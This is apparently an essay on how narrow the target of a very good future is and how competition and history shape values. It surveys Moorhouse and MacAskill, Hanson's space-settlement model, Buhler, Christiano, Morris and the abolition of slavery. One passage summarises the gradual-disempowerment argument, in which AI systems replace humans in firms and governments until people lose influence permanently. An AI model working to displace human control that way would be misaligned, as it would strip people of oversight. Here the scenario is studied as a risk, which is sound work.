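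The factors are also probably not independent. A civilisation thoughtful enough to treat digital minds well would probably take more care over population and wellbeing too. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same value, the mean rises to 0.17 and about 13 per cent of futures are mostly great, roughly twenty times the share under independence. Raising one factor can also lower another. A society that designed one very happy life and copied it everywhere would gain happiness but lose diversity.

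The range of the factors matters even more. If each fell between 0.8 and 1, the mean would be 0.59 and no future could score below 0.33. People want to be happy and free, so at least some factors should do better than chance even if nobody is trying to produce the best possible world. The number of factors is also somewhat arbitrary, and splitting each of the five into two lowers the mean to about 0.001. Attempts to count possible goals have the same problem. The model shows how a world could do well on most things and still lose most of its value, but its percentages are not estimates for the real future.

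### When value grows with resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if mostly-great futures would be very unlikely by its standard, say below 1 per cent, in a world where people try no harder than today to bring about whatever is best. On an easygoing view, a wide range of futures are nearly as good as the best.

On a linear view, of which the total view of population is the usual example, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If the others went to waste, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one twenty-billionth of the possible value. A mostly-great future therefore has to use most of the available resources.

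On a linear view of value, each region of the universe adds its own value, whatever exists elsewhere. Some arrangement of matter must then give the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as many times as possible. The arrangement might be a planet with a very long history, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If this arrangement is far better than almost anything else, a universe full of people who are merely happy and free misses most of the possible value.

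The evidence that the best uses are so much better is suggestive at most. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect Russell was exaggerating, and an experience's intensity is not the same as its value. A better reason to believe it is that all human brains are much alike, and minds built differently might be capable of experiences far beyond ours. Even a modest probability of that makes the expected gap in value large.

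Yudkowsky thinks a lack of boredom would ruin the future, and endless repetition of one arrangement sounds like the future he describes. He and a believer in the total view might both be content if the arrangement were a whole planet with a rich history. But if it were a sugar-cube-sized unit of bliss, the believer's best possible future would be nearly worthless to Yudkowsky, even though both are human and value happiness.

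### When value has a ceiling

On linear views, even a very small chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this hard to accept. One way to avoid it is to hold that value is bounded, so that beyond some point further resources add almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are still fussy.

If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, it makes little practical difference. Although an extra pound is worth less to a billionaire than to a beggar, a second extra pound is worth about as much to the billionaire as the first. Similarly, if the universe already contains a vast number of alien civilisations, anything humanity adds is so small relative to the total that its value is almost proportional to the amount added. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely that there are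 that many civilisations, because leading theories of cosmology imply that the universe is far larger than the part we can see, and possibly infinite.

The limit could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Such a view has to combine good and bad things somehow. Let G be the amount of good and B the amount of bad, each measured in star systems' worth, and let f be a function that rises towards a ceiling of 1. A convenient example is f(x) = x / (x + 0.25), which gives a common-sense utopia around one star a value of 0.8. There are two ways to combine them:

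counted separately: V = f(G) − f(B)

counted jointly: V = f(G − B)

Suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² stars within reach with good things, except for one star system's worth of bad. The good things alone are worth almost the maximum of 1. If good and bad are counted separately, the bad things subtract about 0.8, leaving a future worth about 0.2, much less than a utopia around a single star. If they are counted jointly, the future is still worth almost 1. The edition of the essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) therefore says that, when good and bad are counted separately, bad uses of just one part in 10²² of resources could prevent a mostly-great future. The world's wealth is about $400 trillion, and the same share of it would be about four millionths of a cent. If bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, an even smaller share would be enough.

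Joint counting is the exception, because it allows for a good deal of imperfection, but it has odd consequences of its own. Suppose a million galaxies of misery are exactly balanced by some number of flourishing galaxies, so that the total value is zero, the same as extinction. Adding one happy star system would then raise the value to 0.8. And if there is no limit to how bad things can get, small chances of terrible futures may dominate the expected value, so even someone who holds this view might conclude that extinction was preferable.

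A further problem with views that count only the difference humanity makes is that they can favour one option even when another has at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value in the universe, and a better chance of reaching some levels.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that an easygoing view is unlikely to be correct. Their case is less decisive than it may appear, because every view they examine, including the linear ones, has some consequence that is hard to believe. They also set aside views on which some outcomes cannot be compared. Someone who thinks that many excellent civilisations cannot be ranked against each other may not believe there is a single best future to fall short of. Someone else might judge a civilisation by the share of its lives that go well, in which case one bad star system in 10²² would hardly matter. But that view implies that a happy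 village is as good as a happy galaxy.

### When we are unsure which view is right

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who gives equal credence to a linear view, a view with limits in both directions, and a view with an upper limit only. On these views, common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 respectively. The average is 0.53, just enough to count as a mostly-great future.

However, a simple average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this average, anyone who learned this would have to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices about outcomes of a fixed size. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that absurd, because a larger universe should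 not make the linear view less important.

The method can change which option looks best. They compare a cautious option with an ambitious one:

| | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

With a simple average, the ambitious option comes out far worse than extinction, because one of the three views gives the worst future a value of −10,000. If we rescale the views so that value is equally spread out on each, the two options are nearly level, with the cautious one slightly ahead. A third method finds outcomes that seem equally important on two views and uses them to put all the views on a common scale, which makes the ambitious option much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer the last two methods, both of which give the linear view more influence over choices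 between futures better than extinction. They draw no firm conclusion about which option to choose, which seems wise because the ranking depends so heavily on the method.

### Aiming for the best or improving what we have

People can agree that the target is narrow and still disagree about what to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a near-best future to an island that an expedition hopes to reach. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026, a commenter agreed that the island is small but preferred to think of society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters. The commenter thought the crew would probably miss the island whatever they did, so they should improve the ship and look for very good waters that are easier to reach.

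Aiming for an ideal future and making steady improvements conflict less than they seem to. A rise in value from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55, so improvements count even if nobody reaches the ideal. MacAskill also warns against committing today to any one vision of the ideal future. But the commenter leans towards total hedonistic utilitarianism, a linear view on which the best future contains the largest possible sum of happiness. On that view, even a small chance of reaching the ideal could be worth more than a future that seems very good. The preference for steady improvement therefore fits a bounded view, on which value has an upper limit, better than a linear one, unless the chance of reaching the ideal is extremely small.

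Moorhouse, replying to another reader in the thread, listed some outlooks on which a great future is easier to reach. Someone might only need their own corner of the universe to be as they like it, with nothing morally repugnant elsewhere. Someone else might want things that other people can easily provide. Others might trust future people to discover what is valuable and pursue it, since people can hit even a narrow target if they aim well enough. He thinks these positions are weaker than they first appear, but not hopeless.

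He also warned that describing futures as fractions of the best has a "missing mood", because a future near zero on that scale sounds barren even if it would be wonderful to live in.

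## How competition selects values

Counting possible goals is a poor way to predict what a strong selection process would produce. Competition may select strongly among the values of a post-human civilisation, but it would favour the values that spread best, which are not necessarily good.

Competition can select values only if people or groups want different things, and some of those wants lead the people who have them to grow in number or wealth faster than others. Newcomers to a growing group, whether children, copies or recruits, must also take on its values. A celibate religious order can pass on its values by converting people. A company that doubles its staff every year may fail to pass on its values if new employees keep the ones they arrived with.

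### A small advantage over a long time

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, describes the process with the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory:

rate of change of x = x × (f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the group's growth rate, and f̄ is the population's average growth rate. The share rises whenever the group grows faster than average, even if nobody fights and no other group shrinks. The same equation works for shares of wealth or influence.

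Suppose a group holds 1 per cent of the world's resources, and its resources grow 0.1 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. After t years, the ratio of its resources to everyone else's has risen by a factor of e^(0.001t).

| Years | Factor by which the ratio has risen | Group's share of all resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 4,600 | 99 | 50% |
| 7,000 | 1,100 | 92% |
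| 10,000 | 22,000 | 99.6% |

After 80 years the share would be 1.08 per cent, so hardly anyone would notice the change within a lifetime. But the example assumes that the group keeps its advantage and its values for 10,000 years and has room to grow. Even if no other group grew, it would need 22,000 times its original resources by the end. If all the territory had an owner after 1,000 years, and every owner could defend it, the group's share would stay at 2.7 per cent. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether slower groups can claim territory early and hold it.

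Competition has overridden what people want before. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and argues that the rise of agriculture was an example. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it was not really a mistake, since nobody had chosen it.

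The example shows more about ways of life than about ultimate aims, since a farmer could want much the same things as a forager and get less of them. Assadi thinks competition can also change what people value, and that this change may be harder to undo. If competition later stopped, people would be free to choose, but they would choose according to the values competition had produced.

Modern societies seem free to hold values that make them less competitive. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though relaxing the rules would probably help them compete. Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary. People in rich countries live far above subsistence, but if there is a limit to the wealth that anyone can extract from given resources, population growth could eventually bring incomes back down. Technology also changes so quickly that a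 practice suited to one period may be obsolete before it has displaced its rivals. If technology stopped changing, the most competitive practices would have time to displace the others.

### A race across space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) takes this reasoning to its extreme. He models the settlement of space as a wave of "seeds" travelling between "oases", such as stars. When a seed lands, it grows into a colony that launches more seeds. The first to reach an oasis owns it, and nobody enforces property rights in unsettled oases.

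Suppose that each colony at the front of the wave produced two successful daughter colonies on average. Some colonies could then stop growing a little sooner, launch fewer seeds and set off earlier, while still producing at least one successor. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This could continue until there was no slack left to give up. Colonists at a stable front therefore

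maximise x / T, subject to N / A ≥ 1

where x is the distance between one colony and the next, T is the time from one landing to the next, N is the number of seeds a colony launches, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive. At the front N equals A, so a colony that launches a million seeds can expect one to succeed.

A colony at the front that spent anything on comfort, art or happiness would fall behind. Hanson concludes that, far enough out, the leading colonists would mainly value "whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". The paper's title refers to the waste that could result if colonists consumed whatever they reached in order to travel slightly faster.

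However, the colonists at the front would hold very little of the universe. Hanson points out that most of the colonised volume would eventually lie far behind them. He expects few colonists to remain there, and those few to be in a hurry to catch up, which would leave large unused resources and lone inhabited planets like ours. The computer scientist Wei Dai suggested on a mailing list that the interior might be relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that it would stay that way for long, and added that a wave might already have passed Earth without staying. So the model is clear about what the fastest settlers would want, but less informative about who would end up using most of the matter in the universe.

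Selection also depends on many generations of settlers whose values can vary. If each hop covers ten light years, a wave of settlement needs a hundred million generations to cross a billion light years. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range settlement, which involves few generations and so gives selection less opportunity to act. But the paper also warns that its long-range alternative was not designed for maximum speed, and that a civilisation with internal competition might settle space differently.

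Enforcing property rights in empty oases would also change the result. Hanson argued on the same mailing list that this would take very large resources, because the police would have to overtake settlers who were travelling as fast as they could sustain. The resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

### What competition might remove

Competition could change values even if nobody leaves Earth. Assadi considers a world run by digital minds that are easy to copy and modify. Suppose a firm runs ten thousand copies of a digital accountant and discovers that a version with no interest in music finishes its work 1 per cent sooner. The firm switches to that version, and its competitors have to follow. The same might happen to humour and friendship, although nobody decided that the world would be better without them. Assadi suggests that such minds might come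 to enjoy their work more, or to be more afraid of doing it badly. Either change might improve output, but the two would lead to very different lives.

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) explores futures in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisations but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. In an extreme case that Assadi also takes from Bostrom, digital minds lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete. The economy could go on inventing and building with nobody there to benefit. But if some kinds of thinking require consciousness, competition would preserve it, though the experiences might not be pleasant.

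*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (Buhler 2023) generalises Hanson's argument. Other things equal, we should expect values that encourage expansion to be more common among the agents that control the most resources. This selection could happen within a civilisation, as its most expansionist members gain influence, or between civilisations, as the most expansionist ones take more territory. Buhler thinks selection within a civilisation would matter much more than selection between civilisations, unless the civilisation locks in its values early.

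Buhler regards the thesis as trivially true but is quite uncertain how strong the effect would be. If it is strong, he thinks it supports two bleak conclusions: that the most powerful civilisations don't care what the moral truth is, and that they don't care much about suffering. The first would be bad news for moral realists who hope that our descendants will discover what is right. Even if some of them did, he sees no reason to assume that their values would compete better than the most expansionist ones. For example, a civilisation that discovered a duty to leave other planets alone would expand less than one that hadn't.

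His conclusion about suffering depends on whether suffering would be useful. A reader of the essay imagined that reaching the most advanced technology required running computer processes that suffer. Civilisations that refused to run them would lose to those that did, including some that disliked suffering but accepted it to get the technology. The reader also suggested that if there were many routes to the same technology, a compassionate civilisation could take one without suffering. Selection works against compassion only to the extent that compassion slows a civilisation down, and nobody has shown that it would slow an advanced one much.

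Another reader thought the selection within our own civilisation was fairly weak, because the people competing to control AGI seem more expansionist than average, but not drastically so. Strong selection, in this reader's view, would need many different agents competing over a long period. Buhler replied that the race for space has not begun, so we shouldn't expect to see its effects yet. He imagined one group that wants to expand whatever the risk and another that will expand only if it can do so safely. If they compete separately, the cautious group falls behind. If its members join the other group to make it safer, they slow the project down and gradually lose their places in it. This is plausible as long as caution puts a group at a large disadvantage, though a reckless group could also drop out of the race by destroying itself.

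### Expanding first and caring later

Buhler thinks a better reason for doubt is that agents who don't value expansion for its own sake may still choose to expand. He cites a thought experiment by Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, about two civilisations competing for space. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the "Locusts" want only to spread. The Eudaimonians can expand as fast as the Locusts if they don't stop to build homes along the way. They can claim everything within reach first, and then use it to make people happy.

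Caring about what happens at the end would then barely slow a civilisation's expansion. A Eudaimonian probe needs the same engines, shielding and factories as a Locust probe, plus some instructions about what to do at the end. Suppose those instructions slowed it by one part in a billion. After a billion light years it would be one light year behind, which is less than the usual distance between neighbouring stars. Even that handicap would eventually be decisive in an infinite race, but this race is finite because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. If the two civilisations started level, each might get about half of the reachable galaxies. On a linear view of value, the Eudaimonians' half alone could be worth about half as much as a best feasible future.

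The instrumental convergence thesis supports this argument. If agents with almost any final goal will expand, their final goals will have less effect on how fast they grow, so competition will select less strongly among those goals.

The strategy's success depends partly on whether the Eudaimonians' values can stay intact as they expand. After millions of generations, their probes must still be willing to stop expanding and start building homes. Biological inheritance would be a poor way to preserve that willingness, but computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct any errors. The Eudaimonians must also be able to keep what they have claimed. If the Locusts can attack them at any time, they may have to devote so many resources to defence that few are left for happiness.

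Settling space first and acting on one's values later also doesn't work for every set of values. Someone who thinks the stars should remain untouched cannot settle them first and leave them untouched later. A civilisation that refuses to create suffering minds may have to accept slower probes if the fastest ones need such minds. So selection may be weak among values that differ only over how to use the universe after it is settled, but much stronger against values that forbid settling it or rule out some of the fastest ways to do so.

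Technology could reduce even that difference. One of Buhler's readers suggested that very efficient propulsion, perhaps powered by small black holes, might let even slightly expansionist civilisations spread at nearly the speed of light. More expansionist civilisations would then have little advantage in speed.

### Patience and what it serves

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who extended Shulman's argument, also claims that natural selection favours patience. Suppose two families each inherit £1 million and earn 5 per cent a year on their wealth. One spends 4 per cent of its fortune every year and the other spends 1 per cent, so their fortunes grow by 1 per cent and 4 per cent a year. After 200 years, the first family has about £7 million and the second has about £2.6 billion, or 99.7 per cent of their combined wealth.

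Christiano expects competition to favour people who care about the distant future over people who mainly care about their own lives. Someone who wants a comfortable old age must eventually spend money on it, while someone who wants the world to be good in a thousand years can keep investing. If people's hopes for the distant future are mostly decent, the most influential people will eventually have decent aims.

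Crawford accepts for the sake of argument that caring about the future brings influence, but points out that fanatics care about it too. He imagines a population in which 1 per cent care about the future and have values Christiano would like, 0.2 per cent are fanatics, and everyone else thinks only about the short term. The three groups grow at rates of 1.5, 1.8 and 1 respectively. The benevolent group's share rises quickly at first, but peaks at just over 20 per cent and then falls. At that peak, fanatics already make up about half the population.

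Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever. In another of his examples, the fanatical groups take turns growing very fast and shrink the rest of the time, and a benevolent group with steady growth can end up outnumbering them. He also gives reasons why benevolent people might do better, such as being more willing to compromise. But fanatics may be more willing to seize power by force, and frightened people may find them appealing. He concludes that we shouldn't be confident about who will win, which seems fair given that he chose the growth rates himself.

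The colonists in Hanson's model are an even simpler example of patience without altruism. They are infinitely patient about any investment whose returns keep up with the colonisation wave, and they use their patience to produce more colonists. A selfish person who expected to live for a million years would also have good reason to save. Patience helps with almost any long-term goal, so it is little evidence of what the goal is.

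Crawford also questions whether caring about the future brings influence over it. People who care about the future and recognise how much they don't know may hesitate to do anything irreversible, while someone concerned only with their own power may reshape institutions without worrying about what happens in a thousand years. This objection is serious if a few early decisions settle everything, but weaker if competition continues for a very long time, because patient people can wait and those who take power for short-term reasons may use it up.

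### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that ordinary competition could remove humans from power even if no AI system ever tried to take over. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need them as workers and customers. This gives both some reason to serve human interests. As AI systems take on these roles, institutions will need people less, and people will find it harder to influence them.

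Each step could make sense to whoever takes it. A firm replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have done so, and a government lets AI systems draft its policies because they do it better. Changes in one area then encourage changes in others. For instance, AI-run companies might use their wealth to influence politics, and the resulting laws might make it easier to run a company without humans. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could be permanent. Institutions might continue to pursue profit or military strength long after those stopped being useful to anyone.

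One possible reply is that people would still own the AI systems, and that faithful systems would warn their owners of the danger. Owners could then vote for restrictions or invest differently. But an owner who gives up profit to heed a warning may lose out to one who ignores it, so the warning would help most if AI also made it easier for owners to agree on common rules. Ownership also depends on courts and police that might no longer need people's support.

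It is also debatable how much being needed by institutions has ever protected people. Slave-owning societies depended on enslaved workers and still treated them horribly. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, though pensioners can vote. Being needed seems to help people mainly when they can refuse to cooperate, and laws or moral concern can protect people who are not needed. The argument therefore gives good reason to worry about losing bargaining power, but it doesn't show that institutions would stop serving people as soon as they no longer needed their labour.

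### When selection stops

Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, writes that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Some might strip their surroundings as fast as possible, while others might disturb them as little as they can. Without coordination, selection would decide between them. Assadi lists three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack.

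A world government, or any other singleton, could ban practices that would otherwise give one group an advantage over the rest. For example, it could forbid firms to remove their digital workers' capacity for joy, and no foreign competitor would benefit from the ban. No such government has ever existed, and one that formed might not last. Assadi notes that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time Earth has left to support life.

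Separate powers can sometimes coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Every day each fisher moved to the next spot, so everyone had a turn at the best places, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Coordination is harder when people cannot trust each other's promises. If two countries agreed that one had a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they might settle the dispute by giving it 60 per cent of the territory, but the stronger country could then use its gains to demand more.

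Technology might help here, since rivals could jointly build robots to enforce their treaties, or AI systems could show each other their code to prove that they will keep a promise. Assadi is not convinced that this would work. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write software that seemed to verify nuclear disarmament but secretly let one side cheat. The winning program looked harmless but would accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead. And if future AI systems resemble today's neural networks, reading their code may reveal little about what they will do.

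If defence is easy enough, groups don't need to agree on anything. The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean could remain hunter-gatherers while farmers took over the mainland, because for a long time farmers could not reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will similarly isolate groups of galaxies from each other. A civilisation that had used Shulman's strategy would by then be safe from its rivals in other galaxy groups and could do as it liked.

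Assadi combines the conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

He gives no estimates of his own. Someone who put the three probabilities at 50, 70 and 60 per cent would get a lower bound of 21 per cent. For the bound to fall below 1 per cent with equal probabilities at each step, each condition would have to be almost 80 per cent likely even if the previous ones had failed. The figure would be lower if there were an appreciable chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first.

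The bound assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions fail. But selection on values would also stop if AI served every goal equally well. Suppose every group had equally capable AI systems to plan its investments, recruit supporters and defend its territory. Groups willing to use the same methods might then grow at the same rate whatever they ultimately wanted, and none of their values would spread at the expense of the others. They might still waste much of their resources on competing, so the future could be one nobody would have chosen, even though competition had not changed anyone's values.

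An evolutionary future need not be bad. Assadi points out that the present world is largely a product of evolution and contains many good things. But he sees no reason to expect that what spreads best will be exactly what is best, so an evolutionary future could fall far short of what was possible. He is also cautious about trying to prevent such a future, because attempts to stop competition may fail if competition determines history, and attempts to create a world government could produce a global tyranny.

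Stopping competition would not be enough to make the future good. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, blames Darwinian competition for all the suffering in the world so far, but thinks that ending that competition on a large scale would probably not end suffering. A world government with no rivals could still keep factory farms.

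## What history shows about how values change and last

Competition could shape a post-human civilisation's values, but human history is our only record of whole societies changing theirs. Over the last few centuries, attitudes to slavery, women, democracy and sex have changed in much of the world, and most people now think they changed for the better. Whether we can expect similar changes in the future depends on what caused these ones. If values follow from how a society makes its living, a forecast of future economies is also a rough forecast of future values. If the big changes depended on accidents, history may mainly show how differently values could have turned out.

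### Values that suit an economy

The historian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that the way a society captures energy largely determines which values succeed in it. He identifies three broad value systems over the last 20,000 years, focusing on attitudes to hierarchy and violence.

| Source of energy | Attitude to hierarchy | Attitude to violence |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Against most kinds | Fairly tolerant |
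| Farming | In favour: rulers over subjects, rich over poor, men over women | Less tolerant |
| Fossil fuels | Against political and gender hierarchy, less so against gaps in wealth | Very intolerant |

Foragers move around too much to accumulate property, and anyone who is bullied can leave and camp elsewhere, so it is hard for anyone to become a chief. Farmers stay put and need irrigation, roads and ports, and the societies that organised these from the top down tended to outcompete the others. With farming, the average number of births per woman rose from a little over four to nearly seven, and grain needs a lot of threshing and grinding, so most farming societies kept women at home. Industrial economies did better when they gave more people education, freedom and a say in government.

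In *#134* by Wiblin and Harris (2022), a podcast interview, Morris says that energy sets the advantages and disadvantages of each choice but does not determine values. People are free to experiment, but they suffer badly if they stray too far from what works. Athens and Sparta, for example, both lived by farming but had very different politics and relations between the sexes.

The best evidence for the theory is that foragers on different continents, who had no contact with each other, mostly arrived at similar values, and so did farmers. This kind of evidence is much weaker for industrial values, because industrialisation began around the North Atlantic and spread from there. Its association with democracy and women's rights could reflect the culture of the countries that industrialised first. Morris himself says the correlations are very strong but leave room to argue about the cause.

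Wiblin suggested a different mechanism, in which fossil fuels made people rich enough to spend time on moral argument and act on their conclusions. Morris replied that this might well be right, and that it was really his own theory, since energy would still be the ultimate cause. However, the two mechanisms support different forecasts. If wealth improved values by giving people time to think, greater wealth might improve them further, but if values spread because they were advantageous, they could disappear when they no longer are. Morris puts more weight on competition, but doesn't think anyone can yet show which mechanism was responsible.

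*Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli, 2016) argues that Morris overstates how much energy shapes values. Trading cities such as Athens and Venice had unusually modern values long before fossil fuels. Morris attributes this to the extra energy they obtained through trade, but Ranalli thinks a better explanation is that merchants need law, social mobility and room for initiative. He also points out that Morris leaves out herding peoples, whose warriors became the ruling class in much of Eurasia and brought their own code of honour. If Ranalli is right, a forecast of future values should start from how society will be organised, which we can't infer from how much energy it will use.

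Another weak point in Morris's account is his claim that slavery was functionally necessary in farming societies. Ranalli answers that many farming societies did without it. If slavery was optional for them, industrial societies may also have been able to keep it.

### Whether slavery had to end

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that economic change did not make the abolition of slavery inevitable, and that it might never have happened. He draws on *Moral Capital* (2006), in which the historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains why an organised movement against slavery appeared in Britain in the 1780s, when many people had already disliked slavery without doing much about it. Brown gives the American Revolution a large role. During the dispute, each side used slavery to accuse the other of hypocrisy, and after losing the war many Britons were anxious to show that their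 empire was still virtuous. Quakers and evangelical Christians were ready to turn that anxiety into a campaign. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown says that abolitionism could easily have failed to take off.

The economic evidence gives MacAskill some support. Slavery was still very profitable for many owners when Britain turned against it. In the 1830s Parliament agreed to pay slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. Danaher thinks it is probably no accident that abolition followed the start of the Industrial Revolution, because machines reduced the need for slave labour. In the short run, though, British cotton mills increased demand for cotton grown by slaves in the American South. In the twentieth century, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union combined heavy industry with forced labour on a huge scale.

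Individuals may have mattered too. *Celebrating Benjamin Lay* describes a Quaker with dwarfism who spent 27 years haranguing his fellow Quakers in Pennsylvania about slavery and was expelled by several communities. He could plausibly have given up, but someone else might then have taken his place.

Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill credits moral persuasion with what revolution, war and payments to slave owners achieved. He praises Lay but never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the slave revolt in what is now Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln. This is a good objection to the idea that moral argument was enough, but it does little to make abolition look inevitable. If abolition needed military victories as well as campaigners in London, it could have failed in more ways, since Louverture's and Lincoln's armies could both have lost.

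Many of the countries that abolished slavery did so under pressure from Britain, so they don't count as independent evidence that abolition was likely to happen anyway. MacAskill admits that abolition essentially happened once, in a single wave, and that this makes it hard to know how contingent it was. It might be like electricity, which almost any society would adopt once someone had the idea, or like the necktie, which spread around the world although men could easily have ended up wearing something else. In a later interview quoted in *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, he says only that abolition was "at least arguably" significantly contingent, which is about as much as the evidence can support.

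Morris and MacAskill disagree less if we separate when a change happens from whether it happens. Morris thinks accidents and individuals matter more for narrower questions. Without the engineer James Watt, he says, Europe would still have come to dominate the world, but probably later and perhaps from a different centre. Likewise, even if slavery was bound to decline in industrial societies, it could have lasted another two centuries if Britain's abolitionists had failed. Such a delay would matter enormously to the people enslaved, and it would also affect the far future if a civilisation permanently fixed its values in the meantime.

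### When nobody needs human labour

Morris's theory suggests fairly clearly that equality could decline in an economy where machines do all the work. If equality spread because industrial societies gained from educated, mobile and willing workers, that gain disappears when the workers are machines. The machines' owners might lose little from hierarchy, and over time their societies might come to think of it as natural. But the theory doesn't imply a complete return to farmers' values. Farming societies confined women to the home partly because of the work there, and machines could do that work too. Equality between the sexes might therefore survive even if political equality did not.

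Morris is reluctant to make detailed forecasts. He expects a fourth system of values to replace ours and thinks we would probably find some of it offensive, just as an ordinary Englishman of 1720 would have been appalled to hear that his wife would go out to work and that he could no longer own slaves. Ranalli is more hopeful and thinks modern values could last in a world powered by nuclear or renewable energy, provided the state still gives people the security to pursue their own aims. His reply is more convincing for a change of fuel than for the end of human labour, which would change social organisation itself.

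On MacAskill's view, a society might stay committed to equality after human labour ended, even if equality no longer made anyone richer, because earlier generations had written it into law and taught it to their children. It might equally lose that commitment to a movement that nobody foresaw. The abolition case also suggests that a society could become rich and well educated without ever starting a campaign on behalf of digital minds, for example. So MacAskill's account allows for a wider range of outcomes than Morris's and gives less guidance on which is likely.

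### The trend towards liberal values

The World Values Survey, which has recorded people's beliefs in many countries since the early 1980s, has found that societies tend to move from "traditional" values, such as religious faith and deference to authority, towards "secular-rational" ones as they industrialise. As their economies then shift towards knowledge and services, they tend to move from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, towards "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and personal freedom. Democracy is now so widely respected that most dictatorships present themselves as democracies.

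Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) offers three explanations for why people's values have improved, none of which gives any reason to expect the improvement to continue. An optimist might instead think that values have improved because people are becoming wiser, and that they will go on doing so.

One explanation is that liberal values happened to benefit from a single large historical trend. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, they might be much more authoritarian. Another explanation, close to Morris's theory, is that liberal values suit a post-industrial economy, perhaps because societies that hold them grow faster. If so, they would lose that advantage once human labour lost its economic value. The last explanation is that global trade and the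 fear of war give countries an incentive to resemble each other. Pressure to conform can change what people sincerely believe. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after its president announced a conveniently timed revelation during a long dispute with the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

All of these explanations, including the optimist's, predict the trend the surveys found, so we can't use the trend to choose between them. A better test would be a moral issue where nobody gains money, allies or votes by behaving better. The treatment of farmed animals comes close. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year, mostly in countries whose other values had become more liberal. One case can't show which explanation is right, but this one fits the view that moral concern spread furthest where it was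 useful or where those who benefited from it could demand it.

Forethought also argues that even if past progress was real and had a reliable cause, that cause may not work for the beings who matter most in a post-human civilisation. Women, workers and racial minorities won many of their rights by protesting, striking and persuading. Chickens and people who will never exist can't do any of these things, and designers could make digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never object.

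### Why progress looks inevitable

People usually judge the past by the values they hold now. Since those values are the product of the changes in question, history is almost bound to look like an advance towards them. A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a society has a view on each of 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and each view has a 10 per cent chance of flipping every century, for no good reason at all. The expected agreement between two dates k centuries apart is

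agreement = (1 + 0.8^k) / 2

| Centuries before the present | Questions on which people then agreed with us |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 |
| 2 | 82 |
| 5 | 66 |
| 10 | 55 |

Nothing in the model makes values better or worse, yet a historian in this society would see a thousand years of steady moral improvement, speeding up towards the present. The formula is the same in both directions, so someone from a thousand years ago who could see the whole sequence would see a steady decline, from 100 right answers to 55.

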